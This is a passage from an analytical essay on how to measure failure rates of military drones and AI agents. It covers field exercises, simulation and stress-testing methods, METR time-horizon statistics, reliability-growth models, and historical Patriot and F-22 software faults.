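Heat affected both drones and communications equipment. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) describes soldiers draping soaked T-shirts over the antennas of Starlink terminals because they had no contractors in the field to help. Army officials were pleased with the improvised fix, since tougher equipment could cost four times as much. But the terminals had still failed to work as intended, so a fair record would show both the failure and the quick recovery.

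The heat also seems to have mattered more for some tasks than for others. An infantryman who used the Bolt-M, an attack drone made by Anduril, told DefenseScoop that it overheated the longer it stayed in the air, so he had to keep it moving while he looked for targets. A drone that flies straight to a known target might land or strike before it overheats. If so, heat and a long search together cause failures that neither would cause alone. The claim predicts this kind of interaction, and a tester could check for it cheaply by flying short and long searches at dawn and in the afternoon.

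Ridges interfered with radio links, and one scout said they were higher than those his unit knew from Colorado. Climbing them also wore people out. On the first day, his team tried to carry a drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. After that, they settled for two batteries. This meant the team could fly less, which a failure rate per flight would not reflect.

The drones also had successes. A platoon leader who had lost two armoured vehicles used drones to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing his soldiers. The scout said his team hadn't crashed a drone at Fort Irwin since it began using a tripod-mounted antenna to extend the drone's range, but he didn't say how many flights that covered.

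None of this gives a failure rate. On 29 July the Army declared the network ready to spread to more units, while the division's commander called it "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The test command was still working on its results when DefenseScoop published its account on 11 August. The Army therefore can't have based its decision on the final evaluation of this exercise, though the decision may have been sound, since the Army also had ten months of earlier trials to draw on.

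### How exercises mislead

Scripts make an exercise easy to repeat, but they also remove many of the surprises that cause failures. Tests of new Patriot software, for example, had problems particularly when events departed from the script. An Army colonel told Borgeson that earlier experiments with the command network had been strictly controlled and so didn't always show whether the system could withstand real combat. The Army therefore allowed much more "free play" at Fort Irwin. But if a drone fails once during free play, nobody can recreate the confused battle to see whether it would fail again.

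Some of the opposition at Fort Irwin was simulated. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that simulated units sent messages so that the network would carry as much traffic as in a real war. But the Army was still developing its simulation of weak and broken connections, and the officer in charge hoped to have a better model of jamming and similar effects by the next experiment. A network that handled heavy simulated traffic in July might do worse carrying the same traffic over damaged links.

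Safety rules and shared airspace also keep hard missions out of exercises. Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range as more than 12 miles, but the infantryman had flown it less than half that far. Several soldiers said they flew much shorter distances than manufacturers advertise. They had only short windows before other aircraft needed the airspace, so they chose to make more, shorter flights. This gave them more practice, but it probably also made lost connections rarer than they would be at full range.

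A manufacturer's engineers can also distort the results if they stand beside the crew, because they can fix faults before anyone records them and won't be there in combat. For major weapons, US law generally keeps a contractor's employees out of operational tests unless they would have the same role in war.

At Fort Irwin, the division kept manufacturers out of the training area, which was more realistic but made failures harder to explain. Teledyne, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, said it had very little time to train the operators and couldn't immediately tell operator errors from malfunctions. One soldier reported a 30-second delay with the drone, but the company called that "suspect". Testers could settle such disputes by training crews to a fixed standard before the exercise, keeping the manufacturer away during it, and giving both sides the digital logs afterwards.

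The result of an exercise can depend on its scoring rules. In April and May 2026, Ukrainian drone teams faced a US armoured brigade in Combined Resolve, an exercise in Germany. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (2026), which draws partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that observers usually counted a kill when a drone hovered over a vehicle for long enough. The drones scored so many kills that organisers had to put "destroyed" vehicles back into play.

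The hovering rule can overcount kills because it includes drones that reach their targets but don't explode. In Jajcay's count, about 10 drones per 100 sorties hit without exploding, so the rule would have counted 53 kills instead of 43 if all the drones that hit could have hovered first. Even an explosion doesn't always destroy a tank. The rule could also undercount kills, since a hovering drone is easier to shoot down than a diving one.

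Returning destroyed vehicles to an exercise increases the number exposed to attack. Suppose a force starts with 100 vehicles and organisers return 50 destroyed ones. If the drones score 75 kills in all, the loss rate is 75 out of 150, or 50%, not 75%. The returned vehicles may also be easier to find if the drone crews know where they re-enter.

The American troops got better at hiding, spreading out and jamming over the two weeks. This was the exercise's best training result, but it means that organisers should report measurements from the first and last days separately. Combined Resolve also provides little evidence about automation, because TechRadar's account describes people controlling the drones. It is better evidence of how vulnerable armoured vehicles are to skilled drone pilots.

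### What the Pentagon requires

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work.

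This wording rules out a test programme made up entirely of fixed scripts. It doesn't set the number of missions testers must run, or require them to report failure rates separately for easy and hard conditions. A programme could therefore follow the directive and still not show whether failures rise more steeply against an opponent. The directive also doesn't cover a command network, which isn't a weapon.

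The military services carry out most operational tests, while DOT&E oversees the tests of major systems and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office, and that the change would save money and speed up weapons delivery.

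With half the staff, DOT&E has fewer people to notice when a test leaves out the hard missions. The services that run the tests usually also want to buy the weapons, and large trials with opponents who choose their own actions take more planning and more observers than scripted ones. DOT&E and the services' own testers probably do duplicate some work.

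## Using simulation and laboratory benchmarks

A simulator removes most of the practical limits of a field trial. A trial of 2,040 missions, which would take 102 days in the field, takes 17 hours on 20 computers if each simulated mission takes ten minutes. Testers can also change one factor and keep everything else the same, including the sequence of wind gusts, which they can't do on a test range.

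But all those runs measure the simulated drone. Suppose the failure rate under jamming is 20% in the simulator and 35% in reality. Increasing the number of runs from a hundred to a million would estimate the 20% rate more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 35%. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between runs, not for errors in the simulator.

### Searching for failures

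Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to look for the most likely ways a system could fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to test a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. Suppose testers use it on a drone that takes ten seconds to land, with a 10% chance of a strong gust in each second. The method has four steps:

1. The search program chooses whether a strong gust hits the drone in the first second.
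2. The simulator moves the drone forward by one second, and the program chooses again, until the drone lands or crashes.
3. The simulator scores the run. Each choice adds the logarithm of its probability, so rare gusts lower the score. A safe landing also brings a large penalty, which is smaller if the drone nearly crashed.
4. The program repeats this thousands of times and learns which choices score well.

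The penalty makes the program search for crashes, with the logarithms favouring the more likely ones. A particular sequence with three strong gusts has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 1 in 2,100, while one with five has a probability of about 1 in 169,000. If both cause a crash, the program scores the three-gust sequence higher, and engineers should fix that failure first.

The program causes crashes on purpose, so the share of runs that crash isn't a failure rate. The probability of the crash it finds isn't one either. Suppose the program reports a crash with strong gusts in seconds 4, 5 and 6. If the drone crashes only when gusts hit in all three of those seconds, it crashes on 0.1% of landings. If gusts in any three seconds cause a crash, it crashes on 7%. The reported sequence has the same probability in both cases, so the same search result could come from failure rates that differ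 seventyfold.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Importance sampling can estimate the crash rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a gust in each of seconds 4, 5 and 6, and the drone crashes only when gusts hit in all three. A thousand ordinary runs would produce one crash on average, with a 37% chance of none. Testers can instead raise the chance of a gust in each of those seconds to 50%. The drone then crashes in about 125 of 1,000 runs.

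To correct for the extra gusts, testers give each crash a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation:

(0.1 / 0.5)³ = 0.008

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs:

125 × 0.008 / 1,000 = 0.1%

The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate, is about 8% of the failure rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 143,000 runs to match that precision.

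The method can give a badly wrong estimate if testers make the wrong conditions more common. Suppose the drone also crashes when gusts hit in seconds 8, 9 and 10, and the testers left the chance of a gust in each of those seconds at 10%. The true failure rate is then about 0.2%, but there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs include no crash of this second kind. In that case, the estimate would be about half the true rate, and the testers could not detect the mistake from the results. They can reduce this risk by first using adaptive stress testing to look for different kinds of crash.

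Importance sampling also requires the real probability of each condition. Weather records can supply it for gusts, but no records can supply it for the actions of an enemy who adapts after seeing what works. Testers can use this method to estimate how often a drone would fail if the enemy jammed the last kilometre of its route, but not how often the enemy will jam it.

### Predicting a field test

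A good way to test a simulator's accuracy is to use it to predict the results of a field test before the test is run. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will fail on 20% of hard missions without jamming and 20% of easy missions with jamming. A team then flies 80 of each. If the simulator is right, the team should expect about 16 failures in each group, and usually between 9 and 23. If the drone fails on 18 of the hard missions and 28 of the easy missions with jamming, the first result is consistent with the simulator's prediction, but the second shows that it underestimated the effect of jamming.

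A small field test can't expose a bad simulator. With only 10 missions, zero to five failures would be consistent with the predicted 20% failure rate. If engineers adjust the simulator until it produces 28 failures, they can't count that match as a success and need a new field test to check the adjusted simulator.

A simulator used to test whether failures grow disproportionately with complexity has to predict their relative increase accurately, but not necessarily their number. If it predicts half the real number of failures in every condition, the ratio between hard and easy missions will still be correct. But if it leaves out a cause of failure that matters only on hard missions, such as radio interference between several drones, it will underestimate the increase.

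### From simulated dogfights to real ones

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has taken AI pilots from a simulator to a real fighter. In its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, software from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its opponent's position, which real sensors can't provide. The software also relied on head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in real training because the planes could collide.

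The next stage used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. AI software first flew it in December 2022 and flew it against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA said in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. It also said that the safety pilots hadn't needed to take over during the dogfights, but it didn't say which side won.

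Software trained in simulation can fly a real dogfight, at least after a lot of further work. But the number of lines of code changed doesn't measure how wrong the simulator was, because some changes may have added new abilities. Proper validation would require comparing the simulator's predictions with the actual results for each type of engagement.

Saab, which makes the Swedish Gripen E fighter, says that software from the German company Helsing flew the aircraft three times in May and June 2025 and faced a real Gripen on the third flight. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate. Simulation can also miss errors that the simulator shares with the software. The YFQ-42A's autopilot used the wrong weight for the aircraft, and a simulator using the same weight would not have revealed the error.

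### Recognising images in bad conditions

Image recognition is easier to test than a whole aircraft, because researchers can add fog or blur to the same photographs and count the errors. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark published by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich in 2019, applies 15 kinds of damage to images, including snow, fog, blur and electronic noise, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, mislabels about 24% of clean images and, on average, about 61% of damaged ones.

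The benchmark applies each kind of damage at five strengths, which shows how errors grow as one condition gets worse. But it applies only one kind at a time, so it can't show how conditions such as fog and noise interact.

Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that a model trained on images with one kind of distortion can match or beat people on that kind but doesn't improve on any other. People cope much better than models with dirt on a lens or missing parts of a picture. This is consistent with distribution shift, since a model that handles heavy rain may fail in light dust.

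Two press reports describe American military software that identified targets poorly in unfamiliar or difficult conditions. Defense One reported in 2021 that an Air Force target-recognition program was right only about 25% of the time on images from a sensor and angle it had not trained on, although its confidence was about 90%. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Project Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

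These figures are old, and no published test report appears to support either. The Maven figure also doesn't show that snow is worse for software than for people, since that comparison would require the soldiers' score in snow. In the Air Force case, the new angle was unfamiliar but not obviously harder.

Adding other sensors might help, because an enemy then has to fool both a camera and a radio receiver. But Jatho and Kroll warn that each extra input also gives the enemy more ways to deceive the software, and they consider it an open question which effect is larger.

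### How AI agents fail on longer tasks

The best-known data on failures and task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the agent can work alone for two hours. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

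Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of these data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided that it hasn't failed already. This chance is called the hazard. The model is the formula for missions made up of independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

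P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts the 80% horizon:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) × T = 0.322 × T

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. From the 59-minute figure, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are.

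Ord's constant-hazard model did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. An agent with a constant hazard and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would have a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than Ord's model predicts.

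Taken at face value, this means that failures grow more slowly than task length. Ord accepted that conclusion in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull, to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was nevertheless similar to those for other agents.

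### How the fitting method shapes the curve

Part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its data. It assumes that the chance of success follows this curve, where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In METR's formula, the hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and rises and then falls if β is above 1. The formula was therefore bound to produce a falling hazard at some point, even if the real hazard was constant. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, so the formula gives it a hazard that falls throughout.

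The curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts that a capable agent will almost never fail on them, so a few odd failures make the whole curve shallower. A March 2026 research note from METR demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes made its record strictly better but lowered its 50% horizon to 9 hours. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

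Gaps in the data can distort the curve too. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it completed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Such comparisons rest on just 14 samples, according to the article.

METR also found a mistake in its method, which it corrected in March 2026. An extra term in the calculation had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. The first estimates for Opus 4.5 came before this correction.

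Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of people's timed attempts at a task fall within about a factor of three of its true length. This noise tends to lower the 80% horizon and, for the most capable models, raise the 50% horizon. When METR roughly corrected for it, the 50% horizons of frontier models fell by about 30%, with an uncertainty range from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

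These problems might explain much of the gap. For recent models, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon 54 minutes. Ord's model would then predict an 80% horizon of about 60 minutes, close to the 54. The changes may not be that large for this model, but the original comparison of 93 minutes with 27 is clearly weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it appears.

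The choice of curve matters even more when very high reliability is required. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data can't show which is right. A military buyer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't trust a figure extrapolated from either curve.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Even a perfectly measured curve of success rate against task length couldn't show whether failures become more likely as an agent works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The hazard, or chance of failure per hour, is constant within every task. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard shared by all tasks would give 25% for two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall only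 because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group.

METR's data do mix tasks like this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third and always fails on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the outcome depended only on task length and independent chance.

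Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used these repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a similar two-hour task. The hazard is falling if two successes on one-hour tasks are as common as one success on tasks longer than two hours, and rising if they are as common as one success on tasks shorter than two hours.

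In METR's current set of tasks, the typical match was with tasks about 1.6 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. No model showed statistically clear evidence of a falling one. The evidence against a constant or falling hazard was much stronger in METR's older set, where it appeared for all five of the most capable models. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the evidence disappeared for all ten of the most capable models.

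The method assumes that repeated runs are independent, and that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that continues for two more hours. If longer tasks are different in kind, a "rising hazard" may mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them. Zhao suggests settling this by running the same task at several lengths. Drone testers could have a drone search the first one, two and four kilometres of the same route, many times each.

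Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve of failures against human time would be nearly flat in one range and steep in another, regardless of what happened within each task.

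### Messier tasks and the latest results

METR's tasks have clear instructions and definite criteria for success, which real jobs often lack. METR's 2025 paper found that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Performance also fell substantially in later work that judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. These results resemble the effect of environmental complexity, but they don't show whether messiness reduces performance more on long tasks than on short ones.

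The original tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models well. METR reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January 2026 take people eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a broader assessment in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

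Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on the messy work their own staff do, and that the gap between performance on this work and forecasts based on benchmarks is widening. The companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate messiness as the cause. It is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a prediction of performance in the field.

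METR's time horizons are even less informative about weapons, because software agents don't have to cope with smoke, a failing motor or an opponent trying to stop them. The data therefore bear on whether failures grow with task length, but not on whether an opponent makes them grow faster.

### What a simulated enemy can't do

A simulator can include an opponent, but its designers decide what that opponent can do. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recommends that targeting software pass simulated tests with allied and captured vehicles, damaged sensors, false signals and outdated information. A system that failed these tests wouldn't be ready for combat, but a system could pass them all and still fail against a trick they didn't include.

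Testers can let the simulated enemy learn instead of following a script. It may then find weaknesses that the scriptwriters never imagined. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human and had learned by playing huge numbers of games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but was weak enough for human amateurs to beat. KataGo's training had left it with a weakness that playing against itself did not correct.

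Even a simulated enemy that learns can use only the actions that the simulator contains. Troops in Ukraine hang nets over roads to catch small drones. If a simulator has no nets, the simulated enemy will never hang one, however many battles it fights. Engineers can add nets once they have seen them in the field, but by then the real enemy may have switched to another tactic.

The simulated failure rate may also be too high. A program that can attack an exact copy of a drone's software 100,000 times, and see the result of every attempt, has an advantage that few real enemies will have. The simulated enemy may therefore be weaker than a real one in some ways and stronger in others, and only field tests against live opponents can show which differences matter more.

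## Allowing for limited operational experience

Armed forces often have to judge a new weapon after a few dozen missions, because live trials are expensive and wars are infrequent. Such a short record can mislead in either direction. Suppose a drone fails on 1% of missions. It has an 82% chance of getting through its first 20 missions without a failure, and its commander may think it is close to perfect. If it fails even once in those 20 missions, its recorded failure rate will be at least 5%, and the commander may ground it.

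### What a clean record proves

After a run of missions without a failure, an analyst can calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. If the rate is p, the chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, testers need about 3,000 missions without a failure to show that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 missions. If it fails once, they need about 4,700 missions, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

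Those 3,000 missions are much weaker evidence about any one kind of mission. Suppose testers spread them evenly over five types of terrain and four levels of jamming. Each of the 20 combinations then gets 150 missions, so the bound for each is 3/150, or 2%. The drone might never fail in 19 of them and fail 2% of the time in the twentieth. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000 for every combination, testers would need 60,000 missions.

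Real missions are usually spread less evenly across conditions. If 2,905 of the 3,000 missions took place in the easiest conditions and only five in each of the other 19, the bound for each of those 19 would be 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few missions.) Analysts can get a smaller bound by assuming that the drone fails equally often in all conditions, but they are trying to find out whether it does.

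A record with no failures also can't show whether the failure rate rises with difficulty. Zero failures in 150 easy missions and 150 hard ones would be consistent with equal failure rates, but also with rates of 0.01% for easy missions and 2% for hard ones, a 200-fold rise.

The time needed to fly 60,000 missions depends on the weapon. Ukraine uses about that many drones in a week, but they are of many types and face jamming that changes quickly. Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so combat will probably never provide even 3,000.

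### Failures too rare to count

Much more testing is needed when a single failure is a disaster. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are safe. Crashes on American roads kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

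Frequent failures are far easier to measure. American drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that self-driving cars crash no more often.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such studies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes, and proposes another method for records with ten or fewer. This criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the same formula as the rule of three.

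Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found a similar limit for software that controls systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such software may need to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, which means about ten billion hours between failures. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

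Backup software doesn't get around this limit. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the system choose each output by vote. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe a hypothetical system in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate of the whole system by a factor of more than 300.

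Testing can go faster if the software makes few decisions. If a program handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, showing that it meets the same one-in-a-billion standard takes about 16 months. But the testers need to know the right answer for every input, and the inputs have to resemble those the program will get in war.

Most weapons don't need a failure rate so low that it takes long operational experience to measure. A cheap attack drone can be useful even if it fails on a tenth of its missions, and a few hundred missions are enough to measure that rate. Limited experience matters for failures such as a false warning of nuclear attack or a missile fired at an airliner, which are too dangerous for armed forces to measure by letting them happen.

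### How failure rates fall with use

So far the failure rate has been constant, but engineers fix faults as they find them. The resulting fall in the failure rate is called reliability growth. A common way to describe it is the Duane model, named after an engineer at General Electric:

C = kT^(−α)

Here T is the total operating time so far, and C is the cumulative failure rate, which is all failures so far divided by T. The constant k sets the starting level, and α sets how fast the rate falls. If α is 0.4, ten times as many hours multiply the rate by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, a cut of 60%. For a fleet that had 10 failures in its first 10,000 hours, the model gives:

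| Total hours | Total failures | Cumulative rate per 100,000 hours | Current rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 158 | 16 | 9.5 |

The current rate is only 1 − α times the cumulative rate, because the cumulative rate includes failures whose causes engineers have since fixed. In the table, the fleet has 30 more failures before engineers' fixes reduce its cumulative rate by the first 60%, and nearly 120 more before they reduce it by another 60%.

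Growth models don't remove the limit on proving very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after engineers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. They fitted a curve in which each repair cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. By that curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

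### The accident record of Predator and Reaper

The Predator drone's accident rate fell as the fleet accumulated flight hours. By the US Air Force's figures, it had 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009 to 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* reports that the fleet's annual flying time tripled from about 79,000 hours in fiscal 2007 to 239,000 in fiscal 2011. The fleet therefore probably flew more hours in the later period than in the earlier one.

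If the later period contains twice as many hours as the earlier one, the cumulative rate fell from 13.7 to 7.8 while total hours tripled, which implies an α of about 0.52. If the two periods contain equal hours, α is 0.57, and if the later one contains four times as many, α is 0.46. The Predator therefore probably improved a little faster than in the example with an α of 0.4. But a Duane curve can fit any two points, so these figures don't show that the rate followed the curve in between.

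Air Force Times reported in 2018 that the accident rates of the Air Force's three main drones had levelled out after falling sharply. The Duane model predicts a very similar pattern even while learning continues. The Reaper flew a record 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017, but if a fleet has already flown two million hours, that many more should cut its cumulative rate by only about 5%. The Reaper had four Class A accidents that year, or 1.4 per 100,000 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.4 to 3.5, which is too wide to detect such a small change.

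Several other things changed while the Predator's rate was falling:

- **The definition of an accident.** According to Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*, the damage needed for a Class A accident rose from $1 million to $2 million around fiscal 2010, close to the boundary between the two Predator periods. Accidents that destroyed an aircraft still counted, so this probably explains only part of the fall.
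- **Training and design.** The Air Force Safety Center credits better pilot training and changes to the airframe. Both are ways of learning from experience, but an analyst can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.
- **Possibly the flights themselves.** If most accidents happen at take-off and landing, doubling the length of an average flight would nearly halve the rate per hour without making any flight safer.

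A new model also has its own learning curve, but it can start with lessons from earlier models. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2010) reports 16.4 accidents per 100,000 hours for the Reaper in its third year of service, when the older Predator's rate had fallen to 7.5. The Predator's rate had been 30 only a few years earlier, so the Reaper may have benefited from some of the lessons learned on the Predator. The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* says that safe procedures developed for the Predator were later applied to other drones.

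Over the five years to 2014, the Reaper had 3.17 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours and the F-16 had 1.96. The Air Force Safety Center has said that the Reaper and Global Hawk had lower cumulative accident rates than the F-16, but the F-16's cumulative rate includes the years when the aircraft was new.

None of these rates separates hard missions from easy ones, although experience builds up at different speeds in different conditions. Suppose a fleet has flown 99,000 hours in easy conditions and 1,000 in hard ones, and each kind of condition has its own set of faults. Suppose both also follow the same Duane curve with an α of 0.4, so hard conditions are no more dangerous in themselves. The cumulative failure rate in hard conditions will still be more than six times as high, because engineers have had less time to find the faults there. Experience could therefore widen the gap between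 easy and hard missions at first, even though it lowers both failure rates. An analyst who wants to separate difficulty from inexperience should compare conditions after the same number of hours in each.

### Faults that more hours didn't reveal

The timing error that let a Scud through at Dhahran in 1991 depended on how long the Patriot's computer had been running without a restart. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's audit office, explains how it worked. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into a form it could use for calculations. The conversion lost about one part in a million. After detecting a missile, the computer used the time and the missile's speed to predict where the radar should look next, in an area called the range gate. As the timing error grew, the range gate moved away from the missile:

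| Hours without a restart | Timing error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had been running continuously for about 20 hours, it could no longer track an incoming missile because the missile fell outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

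Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, to operate for only a few hours at each site, and to shoot at aircraft flying at up to Mach 2. The shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, so after four hours it would have been only about 11 metres for a Mach 2 aircraft. Scuds flew at about Mach 5, and the batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel mostly stayed in one place. A thousand four-hour runs would have given the Army 4,000 hours of experience without revealing what happened after 20 hours of continuous operation.

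On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot lost its target at a shift of 50%, so a simple extrapolation would have given the limit of 20 hours, but Army officials didn't do one. On 21 February they warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

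The data came from Israel because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their Patriots. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Engineers could therefore learn much less from the hours that American batteries operated.

The F-22 fighter had a similar unexpected failure in February 2007, on its first overseas deployment. Twelve of the aircraft were flying from Hawaii to Japan when their navigation systems failed, FlightGlobal reported. Communications failed too, and restarting the systems didn't help, according to Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007). The pilots had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Time attributes the failure to the International Date Line, which the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code couldn't handle, and reports that the manufacturer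 had a patch within 48 hours. The Air Force confirmed a problem with the navigation software but wouldn't discuss the details.

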